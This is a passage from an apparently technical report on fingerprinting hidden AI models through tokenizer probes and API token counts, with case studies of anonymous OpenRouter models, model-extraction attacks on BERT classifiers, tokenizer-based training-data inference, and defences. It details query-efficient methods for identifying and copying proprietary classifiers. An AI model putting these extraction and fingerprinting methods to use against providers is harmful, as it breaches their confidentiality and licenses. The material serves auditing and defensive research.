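| Metamodel (Oh and colleagues) | Preferably probabilities | Training on many known models | 100 to 1,000 | Model family and some training details |
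| Crafted texts (Fu, Sun and colleagues) | Labels | Millions of queries to each candidate | 2,420 | A specific encoder, if unchanged |
| Width and timing (Ellis and colleagues) | Log probabilities and response times | Timing known models | Billions | Approximate size |
| Vector digits (Xiao) | A full vector | 7,000 vectors for each possible answer | 1 | Model and task instruction |
| Lists of integers (Meng and colleagues) | Free text | About 3,500 labelled answers | 1 to 4 | Model version |

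Collision pairs and cutoff probes need no trained attack model, but they can't distinguish models that share a tokenizer. Split probes have the same limit and also need surrogates, which makes them closer to the metamodel approach. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* treats matching token counts only as evidence that two services tokenize and package requests in the same way, not as a reliable test of model family.

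Most methods that distinguish individual models or versions need outputs that a classifier doesn't return. Crafted texts need only labels, however, so an outsider could combine them with tokenizer probes. If the probes pointed to uncased BERT, the outsider could craft texts for just BERT base and BERT large, reducing the requests from 2,420 to 820. They would need a different decision rule, because with two candidates *z* can't exceed about 0.71. They would also first need to test on fine-tuned surrogates whether the crafted texts still work after the weights change.

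## Audits of live model APIs by token count

Many text-generation APIs report how many tokens each prompt used, because customers pay by the token. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, includes the count in every response and takes it from the model's own tokenizer (*Usage Accounting*). Outsiders have used these counts to identify anonymous models.

The inference is the same as with a classifier's scores, but the signal is much clearer because the count rises by exactly one for each extra token. The audits therefore give a rough idea of how well tokenizer identification works under good conditions. Where an API reports no count, an outsider can still measure one by finding where the service cuts off the input.

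### How hidden text adds a constant

The reported token count includes more than the customer's text, because providers wrap that text in a template and often add a hidden system prompt (instructions to the model). The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) gives an example of how to remove this overhead. If "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, then "elephant" accounts for four, however long the hidden text is.

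Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, applies the same idea to two services. Let |*T*(*x*)| be the number of tokens in *x*, and suppose a service puts the same hidden text *s* in front of every user's text *u*. The reported count is

*n*(*u*) = |*T*(*s*)| + |*T*(*u*)|

If two services use the same tokenizer, subtracting their counts gives

*n*₁(*u*) − *n*₂(*u*) = |*T*(*s*₁)| − |*T*(*s*₂)|

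If two services use the same tokenizer, the user's text adds the same number of tokens to both counts, so the difference between the counts is the same for every prompt. This assumes that the hidden text never changes, that both services report their counts accurately, and that no token spans the boundary between the hidden text and the user's. A template that ends in a fixed marker prevents tokens from spanning that boundary.

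If the difference changes from prompt to prompt, either the tokenizers differ or one of these assumptions is false. A constant difference is weaker evidence, like a tie on a collision pair, because two different tokenizers can happen to give the same counts on the texts tested.

When prompts are short, two services with different tokenizers are likely to report token counts that differ by a nearly constant amount. Suppose the first service adds 50 hidden tokens to each prompt, the second adds 20, and the second service's tokenizer produces 5% more tokens from the same text. A prompt that is 10 tokens on the first service will usually be 10 or 11 on the second, so the reported counts will differ by 30 or 29. A prompt that is 200 tokens on the first will be about 210 on the second, and the difference will fall to about 20.

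The results for Pony Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in February 2026, show how often different tokenizers give short strings the same token count by chance. davedean sent the model 17 strings and compared the counts with those of four public tokenizers. The tokenizer of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), matched on 16, but those of Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 each matched on 10 or 11. Six of the strings, including "Hello, world!" and "indivisibility", had the same count under all four tokenizers and so couldn't distinguish them.

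Other strings were much more useful. The digits "123456789012345" took nine tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4, 15 in Qwen and five in the other two. The control markers that open a GLM prompt took two tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4 and six to eight in the other models.

The only mismatch between Pony Alpha and GLM-4 was on a row of three emoji, which took seven tokens instead of nine. The blog post attributes this to a small update and concludes, correctly, that Pony Alpha was probably the forthcoming GLM-5. Requiring every count to match would have ruled out GLM-4's exact tokenizer, perhaps correctly, but ruling out the whole GLM family would have been a mistake.

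### Ox Alpha

Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026. Users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and received no credible answer. An earlier community investigation had noticed a constant difference in token counts, and Xi built on it by sending the same prompts to Ox Alpha and to other models on the platform. Xi counted two models as sharing a tokenizer only if the difference was the same on every prompt, including at least one long text in Chinese and one in English.

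The table gives Ox Alpha's count minus each other model's count.

| Compared with | Three short prompts | Full set of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | about 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | about 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short prompts, Step-3.7-Flash looked almost as good a match as the GLM models. A test that used only those prompts and tolerated a variation of two tokens would have accepted all five models in the table, three of them wrongly. The full test accepted only the two GLM models. It also rejected three other models, from the Ernie, MiMo and Qwen lines, whose token-count differences varied even on the short prompts.

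The remaining risk of a coincidence is hard to quantify because tokenizers often share many of the same merges, so two that agree on one text are more likely to agree on the next. Split probes have the same problem when their results are correlated. Xi therefore reports how often the rule worked instead of multiplying probabilities for separate prompts.

Token counts can be noisy. In another run of 16 prompts, Ox Alpha's count was 75 higher than the GLM models' on all but one. For that prompt, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens and then 20 when Xi repeated it, while the GLM models reported 30 both times. The first pair of counts also differs by 75, so the second looks like a quirk of Ox Alpha's service, perhaps from caching. Xi's rule discards any prompt for which the hidden model gives inconsistent counts. Such a rule should be chosen before seeing which model family each prompt supports, because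 an outsider who discarded prompts afterward could produce almost any result.

On August 26, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of its new model GLM-5.3-Flash. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that some developers had already linked the model's tokenizer to the GLM family. Xi then repeated four of the prompts on the public version of GLM-5.3-Flash, through both OpenRouter and Z.ai's own API. The token count for each prompt was 75 lower than the count reported for Ox Alpha. Two short prompts took 27 tokens each instead of 102, a long Chinese prompt took 123 instead of 198, and a long English one took 122 instead of 197.

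The public version also identified itself as a Z.ai model when asked. The extra 75 tokens could therefore have included an instruction to hide Ox Alpha's identity, although the counts can't show what the hidden text contained.

### What the tokenizer left open

The token test pointed to the GLM-5 generation but could not distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, since both differed from Ox Alpha by 75 tokens. To tell them apart, Xi used the technical details that OpenRouter lists for each model. Of the 422 models in its catalog, 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same maximum output length. Three of the six also had the same settings for step-by-step reasoning: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest".

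Xi reports that keeping only models that accept text, images and video narrowed the list to one. GLM-5.3's public entry didn't list video, so the remaining entry seems to have been Ox Alpha's own, and this last filter probably added nothing.

The catalog showed the version number, 5.3, which could not be determined from the tokenizer. The Flash variant could not be identified in advance from either source. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new architecture but the same tokenizer as related models.

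Published specifications can also mislead. Ox Alpha's listing gave a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the released model has one of 1,310,720, so someone comparing the listing with the final specification might have ruled out the correct model. Xi checked the original listings of ten earlier anonymous releases against the official specifications of the models behind them. Seven matched exactly, two were within 1% and one matched only in part. None pointed to the wrong company, but most of them had already partly disclosed the model's identity.

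Ox Alpha is the only model that Xi identified with the full method before its maker was known. Xi kept dated measurements from August 23 but didn't publish a prediction with an independent timestamp. The result shows that the method can work on a live service, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

The token test can also reveal a change of model. In a controlled experiment, Xi switched an endpoint from GLM-5.3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini without changing its label. Before the switch, the endpoint's token counts matched a stored GLM-5.3 reference on all five prompts. Afterward, the differences ranged from −7 to 23. The test relies on honest reporting, since a provider could rewrite the counts to imitate another model.

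### A test on 24 pairs of models

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* reports a broader test with less encouraging results. The test was an attempt to tell from token counts alone whether two models belong to the same named family. It covered 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter, half from the same family and half from different ones. Each model received 30 texts, including English, Chinese, code, emoji and long repetitive passages, and the whole procedure ran three times.

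For each text, the study subtracted one model's token count from the other's. A pair's score was the share of texts that gave the most common difference, averaged over the three runs. For example, if 27 of the 30 texts in a run gave a difference of 12 tokens, the score for that run would be 0.9.

The study used 12 of the 24 pairs to set the threshold. Among these, the six same-family pairs scored between 0.789 and 1.000 and the six unrelated pairs between 0.267 and 0.533, so any threshold between 0.533 and 0.789 would have separated the two groups perfectly. The study fixed the threshold at 0.725 before collecting data on the other 12 pairs.

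The GLM pair in this first group, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, scored 1.000 in every run, which agrees with Xi's finding. But a pair of Qwen 3.5 models and the two DeepSeek V4 models never reached 1.000, so a strict rule like Xi's would probably have rejected both pairs.

Only six of the 12 held-out pairs met the study's requirement of usable token counts for at least 80% of the texts in all three runs. Some pairs failed because OpenRouter limited the number of requests, one because the account's data policy blocked access, and others because Google's Gemini models answered without reporting a token count.

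Four of the six usable pairs were same-family pairs, and the test recognized two of them, a sensitivity of 0.50. It rejected both unrelated pairs, a specificity of 1.00. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are very wide, at 0.15–0.85 for sensitivity and 0.34–1.00 for specificity. The perfect specificity is therefore weak evidence that false matches are rare. By the same formula, the test would have to reject 35 unrelated pairs without an error to raise the lower limit for specificity to 0.90.

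### The two missed pairs

The two missed pairs were Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 0.544, and newer, dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.433. Unrelated models had similar scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 would have caught the Qwen pair, but a threshold low enough to catch the DeepSeek pair would also have matched some unrelated pairs. Any new threshold would also need testing on new pairs.

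*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* lists several possible causes, including different tokenizers, templates and hidden prompts, but doesn't establish which was responsible. A fixed template or hidden prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the score ignores any constant difference in token count. The difference must have varied from text to text. Different tokenizers would cause that, as would a gateway that sent successive requests to different providers, if each added a different amount of hidden text.

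The DeepSeek result is especially puzzling because the earlier listings of V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.789, enough to pass. DeepSeek documents a single prompt format for the V4 series, which makes it less likely that the templates differ on purpose. But a company that hosts the models may not follow that format, and the token counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it does.

Anthropic's Claude models are a clearer example of a family whose members tokenize text differently. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, but the new version has an updated tokenizer that produces up to about 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found a larger increase for one long system prompt, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was only 1.08. The increase varies too much with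 the text to be a fixed offset, so Xi's test would correctly show that the two versions have different tokenizers.

Token counts cannot distinguish some newer Claude models from one another. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, six Fable and Mythos models all use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7, and a prompt has the same count on each. A token test could still distinguish any of them from Opus 4.6.

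### Why the two audits are compatible

Xi's success is consistent with the missed pairs because the two audits tested different claims. Xi tested whether Ox Alpha had the same tokenizer as particular GLM models, while *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* tested whether token counts show that two models share a family name. The second claim fails whenever a company changes its tokenizer but keeps the name.

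To conclude who made Ox Alpha, Xi also had to assume that no other company was likely to be using the matching tokenizer. That was reasonable for GLM's tokenizer, but it would be less safe for BERT's or GPT-2's, which many developers have reused.

This is another reason to list candidate models by tokenizer instead of by family name. If the list has one entry for "Qwen", based on a single Qwen model, a mismatch could wrongly eliminate the whole family.

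### Lessons for tests on scores

Checking the candidates' tokenizer files locally would have shown that six of the 17 Pony Alpha strings were uninformative. Cutoff probes are the most likely to agree by chance, because they also measure a token count. If a short sentence takes 16 tokens, several candidates may fit. A few longer texts with different scripts, numbers and code would separate them better.

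The missed pairs also show that held-out cases should differ from the development cases in realistic ways. No same-family pair used to set the threshold had counts that differed as much as those of the two missed pairs, so more pairs of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. An outsider calibrating split probes could make a similar mistake by fine-tuning 100 copies of RoBERTa base, setting the threshold on 50 and testing it on the other 50. The test set should also include other backbones and different training reviews.

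The evidence is sometimes too weak to identify a model. Xi declined to identify one anonymous model, Aurora, because its only known specification was a context window of 128,000 tokens, which was common at the time. For another, Big Pickle, the platform didn't provide usable token counts, so Xi named GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 as the most likely candidates with only low to medium confidence.

Counting missing data as a mismatch can make a test look better than it is. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, four of the six unusable pairs were unrelated models. If the study had scored every failed run as zero, the test would have appeared to reject six of six unrelated pairs instead of two of two, with no more evidence. In a score-based test, an answer rounded too coarsely to show any change should likewise count as "cannot tell".

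## What an outsider gains by knowing the model family

Suppose the tests in the earlier sections have narrowed a sentiment classifier's backbone to the BERT models that share one tokenizer. The outsider can download those models, but not the provider's fine-tuned weights or classification head. The value of the discovery depends on the outsider's purpose. The most efficient way to copy a classifier requires knowing the exact backbone, but knowing the tokenizer is enough to learn something about training data or to challenge a vendor's claims.

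### Copying a classifier from its answers

The usual way to copy a classifier is to send it many texts and train a new model on its answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, did this without any examples from the original training data. They sent 67,349 Wikipedia texts to a sentiment classifier built on BERT, then fine-tuned the public BERT on the classifier's scores. The copy gave the same label as the original on 94.9% of test sentences. The queries would have cost about $62 at commercial prices. Using random strings of words instead of Wikipedia texts gave 92.8% agreement. If the API had returned only labels, agreement using the Wikipedia texts would have been 94.2%.

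An outsider who knows the backbone can sometimes manage with far fewer queries. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, considered a developer who leaves a public backbone unchanged and trains only the head. The outsider can run the same backbone locally to get the vector *h* for any text, and can undo the squeezing to recover *z* from the API's score. Each query then gives one equation,

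*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*

in which only the weights *w* and the constant *b* are unknown. If *h* had just two components, three queries would be enough. For example, the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1) with *z* values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.4 give *w* = (0.6, 0.1) and *b* = −0.3. BERT base has 768 components, so there are 769 unknowns. With 769 queries, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test sentence. Fiddler's free allowance would cover that many in four days.

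This method requires the exact backbone, not just its family. DistilBERT has the same tokenizer as uncased BERT base and also produces 768 numbers per text, but the numbers differ. In principle, an outsider can test a candidate backbone by sending, say, 900 queries, solving for the head with 769 of them, and checking the solution on the other 131. The wrong backbone should fail that check if the API returns enough digits.

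Few good classifiers are this easy to copy, because freezing the backbone makes them less accurate. The frozen BERT base classifier scored only 75% on the sentiment test, while one with a fine-tuned backbone scored 91%. Fine-tuning changes *h*, so the public model gives only an approximation of it. When the same algebra was applied to the fine-tuned classifier, 1,821 queries produced a copy that agreed with it about 83% of the time. On MNLI, a harder task with three labels, agreement was 44%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

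Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compare those 1,821 queries with Krishna's 67,349, but their own later experiments make the saving look smaller. When they fine-tuned the public BERT base on a similar classifier's answers to Wikipedia sentences, the copy reached 91.6% agreement with only 1,536 sentences and 93.3% with 6,734. Ordinary training therefore did better than the algebraic method once the hidden backbone had been fine-tuned. Combining the two methods usually improved agreement slightly at the larger numbers of queries, by up to about four percentage points.

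### The cost of guessing the wrong backbone

In all these experiments, the copy started from the same public model as the original. An outsider who didn't know the backbone would have to pick one, and no recent study appears to have measured how much worse a copy of a text classifier is when that choice is wrong. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers.

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied a classifier based on ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, using both the same architecture and different ones. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a smaller network. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) compared a copy built on a close relative of the hidden model with one built on CLIP, an unrelated but much more powerful model.

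| Study | Hidden model | Copy with the same or a related architecture | Copy with a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 61.0% accuracy (same), 59.7% (related) | 60.1% accuracy |
| *DeepTracer* | VGG-like network | 83.49% accuracy (same) | 81.16% to 83.30% accuracy |
| Raj and Varma | ResNet-18 | 64.53% agreement (related) | 77.12% agreement |

In the first two studies, a wrong guess lowered the result by at most about two percentage points. In the third, the outsider did better by ignoring the hidden model's family and using the strongest backbone available. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models for networks of linked items, also reports that copying succeeded with a deliberately mismatched architecture. Its results suggest that the choice of queries matters more than matching the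 architecture.

Another of Raj and Varma's results seems to favour a shared backbone, but the classifiers' accuracy may also explain it. Copies built on ViT-L/16, a large image transformer, agreed with a hidden ViT-L/16 classifier on 94.28% of images but with a hidden ResNet-18 classifier on only 73.20%. The ViT-L/16 classifier was also far more accurate (97.6% against 80.7%), and Oliynyk (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, finds that more accurate models are easier to copy faithfully. Two models that are both nearly always right must agree most of the time, whatever their architecture. The copy of the ResNet-18 classifier was more accurate than the original, at 83.0%, so it may satisfy someone who wants a useful classifier, even though it's a poor replica.

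Choosing the right family doesn't guarantee a good copy. Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to 12,042 multiple-choice questions. On a separate set of questions, the large model scored 72.0% and the copies scored 51.1%, 62.1% and 67.8%, in order of size. Most of the copies' accuracy predated the training, which added only three to seven points. The experiment included no models from other families, so it doesn't show how well a copy from the wrong family would score.

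A copy built on uncased BERT ignores capitals, so training can't make it match the differences in a hidden RoBERTa classifier's scores for texts that differ only in capitalization. Image classifiers don't have this problem. The score differences would rarely change a label, but they would matter for a copy meant to reproduce small score changes.

Even a copy with the right backbone can be unreliable on individual texts. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) used a BERT model to copy a BERT classifier of financial sentiment, and the copy agreed with the original on 92% to 94% of texts. They then made 500 slightly altered versions of the copy by randomly switching off some of its internal connections. With 1% switched off, overall agreement hardly changed, but on about 15% of texts at least one version gave a different label from the copy.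 With 3% switched off, that figure rose to 32%. Although one differing version out of 500 is enough for a text to count, the result shows that many different models can fit the API's answers about equally well. Baltz and colleagues expect more variation when the architectures differ, but they didn't test this.

The evidence so far suggests that knowing the model family makes ordinary copying of a classifier more convenient, and that knowing the exact backbone is a large advantage only when the developer left the backbone frozen. The weaknesses of protective classifiers can also depend on the model family, so knowing the family can matter for security.

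### Traces of training data in a tokenizer

An outsider who identifies the tokenizer can also learn from its public files about the text used to build it. Doing so requires no model weights and no further queries to the API.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) was the first paper to use the order of a BPE tokenizer's merges to estimate how much of its training text was in each language or came from each kind of source. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so each merge shows which pair was most common at that step.

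Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mix of English and computer code, with English making up an unknown share α. The table gives invented counts per 10,000 characters.

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" + "h" | 30 | 5 |
| ";" + line break | 1 | 25 |
| "i" + "n" | 20 | 8 |

If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture as the semicolon pair:

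30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 1α + 25(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.41. If the semicolon pair came next, ahead of "i" and "n", then

1α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 8(1 − α)

and α ≤ 0.47. Two merges have narrowed the English share to between 41% and 47%. A real tokenizer provides tens of thousands of merges. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in sample texts, which never match the original data exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. Their program finds the shares that violate them least.

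They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, it was a little over one point, presumably because those kinds are more alike. Random guesses were off by about 20 points in both cases.

Applied to released tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's training text was 99% English, GPT-3.5's was 63% code, and GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. Llama 3's tokenizer takes its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and about 48% of the text used to learn the rest was non-English.

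These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may not be the text used to train the backbone. RoBERTa splits text with GPT-2's merges, so the 99% figure applies to data that OpenAI collected, not to RoBERTa's own training data. The method also doesn't work on BERT, because its WordPiece vocabulary doesn't record the order of merges. No tokenizer contains information about the reviews that a provider later used for fine-tuning, since fine-tuning normally doesn't change the tokenizer.

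### Testing for a particular website

A copyright holder may want to know whether a developer used one specific collection of text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the first published attempt to infer this from a tokenizer. The paper gives the example of "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's data that became a token in OpenAI's tokenizers.

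Researchers gathered 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, and then tried to work out which sites were in that half. Their best method trains 96 more tokenizers on other random selections of sites, some that include the site being tested and some that don't. It then finds tokens that appear only when the site is included and counts how many of them the target tokenizer has.

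The AUC was 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 0.693 for one of 80,000, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Comparing the order of merges instead did no better than guessing.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens are useful for telling whether a tokenizer's training data included a particular site. In their simplified model, a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 occurrences. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere will become a token whether or not the site is included. A string that occurs 400 times elsewhere and 700 times on the site will become one only if the site is included, so its presence in the vocabulary is strong evidence that it was. One site hardly affects the order of common merges, so merge order can reveal the overall mixture of training data but not a single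 source.

Jain and colleagues therefore measure how much of a site's text consists of tokens that are rare in other tokenizers. On the same benchmark, this raised the AUC from 0.771 to 0.875 for the largest vocabulary and required at most 20 extra tokenizers instead of 96. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other sites, the method correctly flagged 36.8% of the training sites, against 34.6% for the older one. For vocabularies of 140,000 tokens or fewer, the older method correctly flagged slightly more training sites at that threshold.

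The benchmark makes a positive result look more conclusive than it might be in practice, because half of its sites were in the training data. At that rate, about 97% of flagged sites would be true matches. If only one site in 100 had been in the training data, the same error rates would make 27% of flagged sites true matches.

Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary weakened the signal but didn't eliminate it. In one test by Jain and colleagues, deleting roughly 115,000 tokens lowered the AUC only to about 0.59.

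In their main comparisons, both studies covered only BPE tokenizers with at least 80,000 tokens. Of the seven tokenizers compared at the start, only Llama 3's and Qwen's fit that description. BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 use other algorithms, while RoBERTa and ModernBERT have smaller vocabularies, which seem to leak less information. A rare token among Llama 3's first 100,000 merges would be evidence about OpenAI's data rather than Meta's, because Meta copied those merges from OpenAI.

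### Checking what a vendor says

Knowing a classifier's backbone can help a customer decide what to test. A shop that sells in Poland, for example, may want to know whether the model behind its sentiment scores learned from much Polish text. If the classifier turned out to use GPT-2's tokenizer, the shop would have reason to test it on Polish reviews before relying on it. Hayase and colleagues mention outside audits for under-represented languages as a use of their method.

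Tokenizer tests can more easily contradict a vendor's claim about its model than confirm it. If a classifier consistently gives different scores to two texts that differ only in capitalization, "plain uncased BERT" is a wrong or incomplete description of it, but equal scores wouldn't prove the description right.

Pangram, which sells a detector of AI-written text, has partly disclosed how its model works. In *Pangram 3.1*, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe the production model released that January as a decoder-only transformer (the design that most text generators use) with a classification head. They say it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time and has a "standard multilingual tokenizer". They fine-tuned it with QLoRA, which trains small additions to a compressed backbone, and report that training took three days on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

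The document doesn't name the backbone, its developer or its size, and "standard multilingual" could describe many tokenizers. It lists 22 supported languages and says the detector can also work well on others because of "generalization from the LLM backbone". A customer who doesn't know the backbone can't look up which languages it was trained on, so this claim is hard to assess without testing the detector on each language.

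Pangram has been more open about two smaller detectors that it released for researchers. One uses RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and the other uses Llama 3.2 3B. On a test with human, AI-written and AI-edited texts, they were right 88.1% and 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% for Pangram 3.2, the production model at the time. The scores show that neither open detector is the production model, but the production model could still use one of these two backbones or a different one.

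An outside test would have trouble filling the gap. According to Emi and colleagues, the service ignores capitals and spacing and converts characters to a standard form before tokenizing. Two texts that differ only in capitals or spacing should therefore get the same result whatever the tokenizer. A customer who needs the answer would do better to ask for it in the contract.

Knowing the backbone's name also doesn't tell a customer what a classifier's labels mean. Du and colleagues developed a method that addresses this question using labels alone. Across five known classifiers, the texts it generated to represent a label received that label about 92% of the time on average. The method also identified the task of an undocumented classifier on Hugging Face.

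### Checking whether someone has broken a license

The owner of a model may suspect that a competitor is using it without permission. Pangram's two open detectors, for example, have a license that forbids commercial use. If a company secretly sold access to the RoBERTa-large version, a tokenizer test could identify RoBERTa's tokenizer. But any classifier built on the public RoBERTa would give the same result, so a match would only justify a closer look.

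The closer look has to involve the weights. The detector is public, so Pangram could run it locally on a few hundred ordinary texts and compare its scores with the competitor's. An unmodified copy should give the same scores, apart from small numerical noise. If the competitor had fine-tuned the model further, the scores would differ, and Pangram would need a method that still works after fine-tuning.

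Some owners prepare for copying by adding a watermark, a pattern of unusual responses that a copy should inherit. *DeepTracer* tests one kind of watermark on copies of an image classifier made by training on its answers. The watermark appeared in 83.45% of checks when the copy had the same architecture as the original, but in only 42.30% when the copy used DenseNet161, a much deeper network. The copies' accuracy hardly depended on their architecture, so a copier could weaken the watermark and lose little accuracy. Copying a text classifier onto a different backbone would usually change the tokenizer too, and a tokenizer test would then wrongly suggest that the two classifiers were unrelated.

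## Which defences close the leak, and what they cost

A provider can make any of these probes harder, but most defences that stop one kind leave another working. Cutoff probes are especially hard to stop by altering the output, because a whole sentence changes the score much more than a capital letter or a split word does. The table gives the likely effect of each defence on a sentiment classifier. Nobody appears to have tried these defences against tokenizer probes, so the entries are based on how the probes work and on experiments with copying attacks and text generators.

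| Defence | Collision pairs | Split probes | Cutoff probes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text into one form | Stops most | Stops those that rely on capitals or unusual characters | No effect | Loses capitals and some symbols |
| Rounding or bands | More requests | More requests | Little effect | No fine thresholds for customers |
| Labels only | Many more requests | Many more requests | Little effect | No measure of confidence |
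| Random noise | More requests | Many more requests | Little effect | Wrong labels near the threshold |
| Random re-splitting of words | More requests | Weakens | Little effect at low rates | Accuracy, or retraining |
| Purpose-built or byte-level tokenizer | Hides the family | Hides the family | Hides the family | Further pretraining, often slower service |
| Two backbones averaged | Misleads strict elimination | Weakens | Can reveal both | Roughly double the computing |
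| Rate limits and detection | Little effect | Adds days | May catch | Delays or blocks heavy users |
| Short limit on input length | No effect | No effect | Stops | Refuses long texts |

### Cleaning the text

A collision pair becomes useless if a cleaning step makes its two strings identical before they reach the tokenizer, because their scores then tie whatever the tokenizer is. Unicode normalization gives equivalent strings a single binary form. NFC normalization is enough to disable the accent pair, NFKC also disables the width pair, and lowercasing disables the case pair. None of these steps changes the two hieroglyphs in the symbol pair, so the provider would also have to replace rare characters with one placeholder.

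NFC does almost no harm to honest users, and the Unicode Consortium recommends it for general text. It considers NFKC more suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers, because NFKC loses information, for example by turning "2⁵" into "25". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives a similar warning about mathematical notation, where the style of a letter can change its meaning. Lowercasing removes the emphasis in "It was GREAT", which a sentiment classifier might otherwise use.

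Split probes still work because cleaning doesn't change an ordinary lowercase word such as "wonderful", so the tokenizer splits it as usual. The outsider loses probes that depend on capitals, since "Hollywood" and "hollywood" become identical and "SolidGoldMagikarp" is no longer a single token once lowercased. But tokenizers with vocabularies of 50,000 and 128,000 entries split many lowercase words differently too. Cutoff probes built from lowercase words also still work, because cleaning doesn't change how many tokens those words take up.

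### Rounding, bands and labels

Rounding hides small differences. The scores in the earlier RoBERTa example show how quickly strict elimination loses power as the API returns less detail.

| Output | Pairs that still differ | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Three decimals | All four | RoBERTa, Llama 3 |
| Two decimals | Accent, width | RoBERTa, Llama 3, BERT multilingual cased |
| Five equal bands | Width | All except XLM-RoBERTa |
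| Label only (threshold 0.5) | None | All |

The outsider can recover much of this by choosing base texts that score close to a rounding point or threshold. With five equal bands, a change of 0.04 crosses a boundary for about one randomly chosen text in five, so the outsider needs roughly five times as many texts. Honest customers can't recover the lost detail so easily. For example, a shop that wants staff to read the most negative 3% of its reviews can't pick them out from five bands.

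Rounding has already failed against a different attack, which recovers a small network's weights from its outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which rounding hid the tiny output differences that the original attack relied on, so attackers compared inputs that were further apart. Other attacks of this type need only labels. All of these attacks rely on varying numerical inputs smoothly, which text doesn't allow, but a cutoff probe gets around rounding in a similar way. Its two endings scored 0.81 and 0.23 in the earlier example, far enough apart to produce different labels.

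The outsider can also detect small differences from labels by counting them over many texts. Suppose a split raises *z* by 0.1, and the outsider has 100 texts whose *z* values are spread evenly within 0.5 of the threshold on either side (scores from about 0.38 to 0.62). The split should change the label of about ten. Testing both versions of each text takes 200 requests, which is one day of Fiddler's free allowance. Finding the texts takes additional requests.

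*Label Forensics*, a December 2025 study by Du and colleagues, uses a count of this kind to measure how far a sentence is from a boundary. A language model writes sentences around dictionary words, and the investigator keeps those that receive a given label. A second program rewords each sentence more and more freely, and a binary search finds the point at which fewer than about 70% of the rewordings keep the label. A sentence that usually keeps its label even when heavily reworded is probably a typical example of its category. From such sentences, the method summarized the top grade of a five-grade sentiment classifier as "successful, happiness". It did worse on a spam filter, summarizing the label for legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness".

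Du and colleagues compared the sentences for each label of the undocumented Hugging Face classifier with those for known classifiers. Label 0 was closest to "very negative" (a similarity of 0.36) and label 1 to "very positive" (0.32). But label 0 was nearly as close to the spam filter's "legitimate" label (0.31), so the sentences themselves, which were plainly critical or approving, are better evidence of what the labels mean than the similarity scores. The study shows that withholding a classifier's scores doesn't keep its behaviour private.

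### Adding noise

Noise forces the outsider to repeat each request and average the answers. If the provider adds noise with standard deviation σ to *z*, and a probe changes *z* by δ, the difference between two averages of *n* scores reaches three standard errors when

*n* = 2(3σ/δ)²

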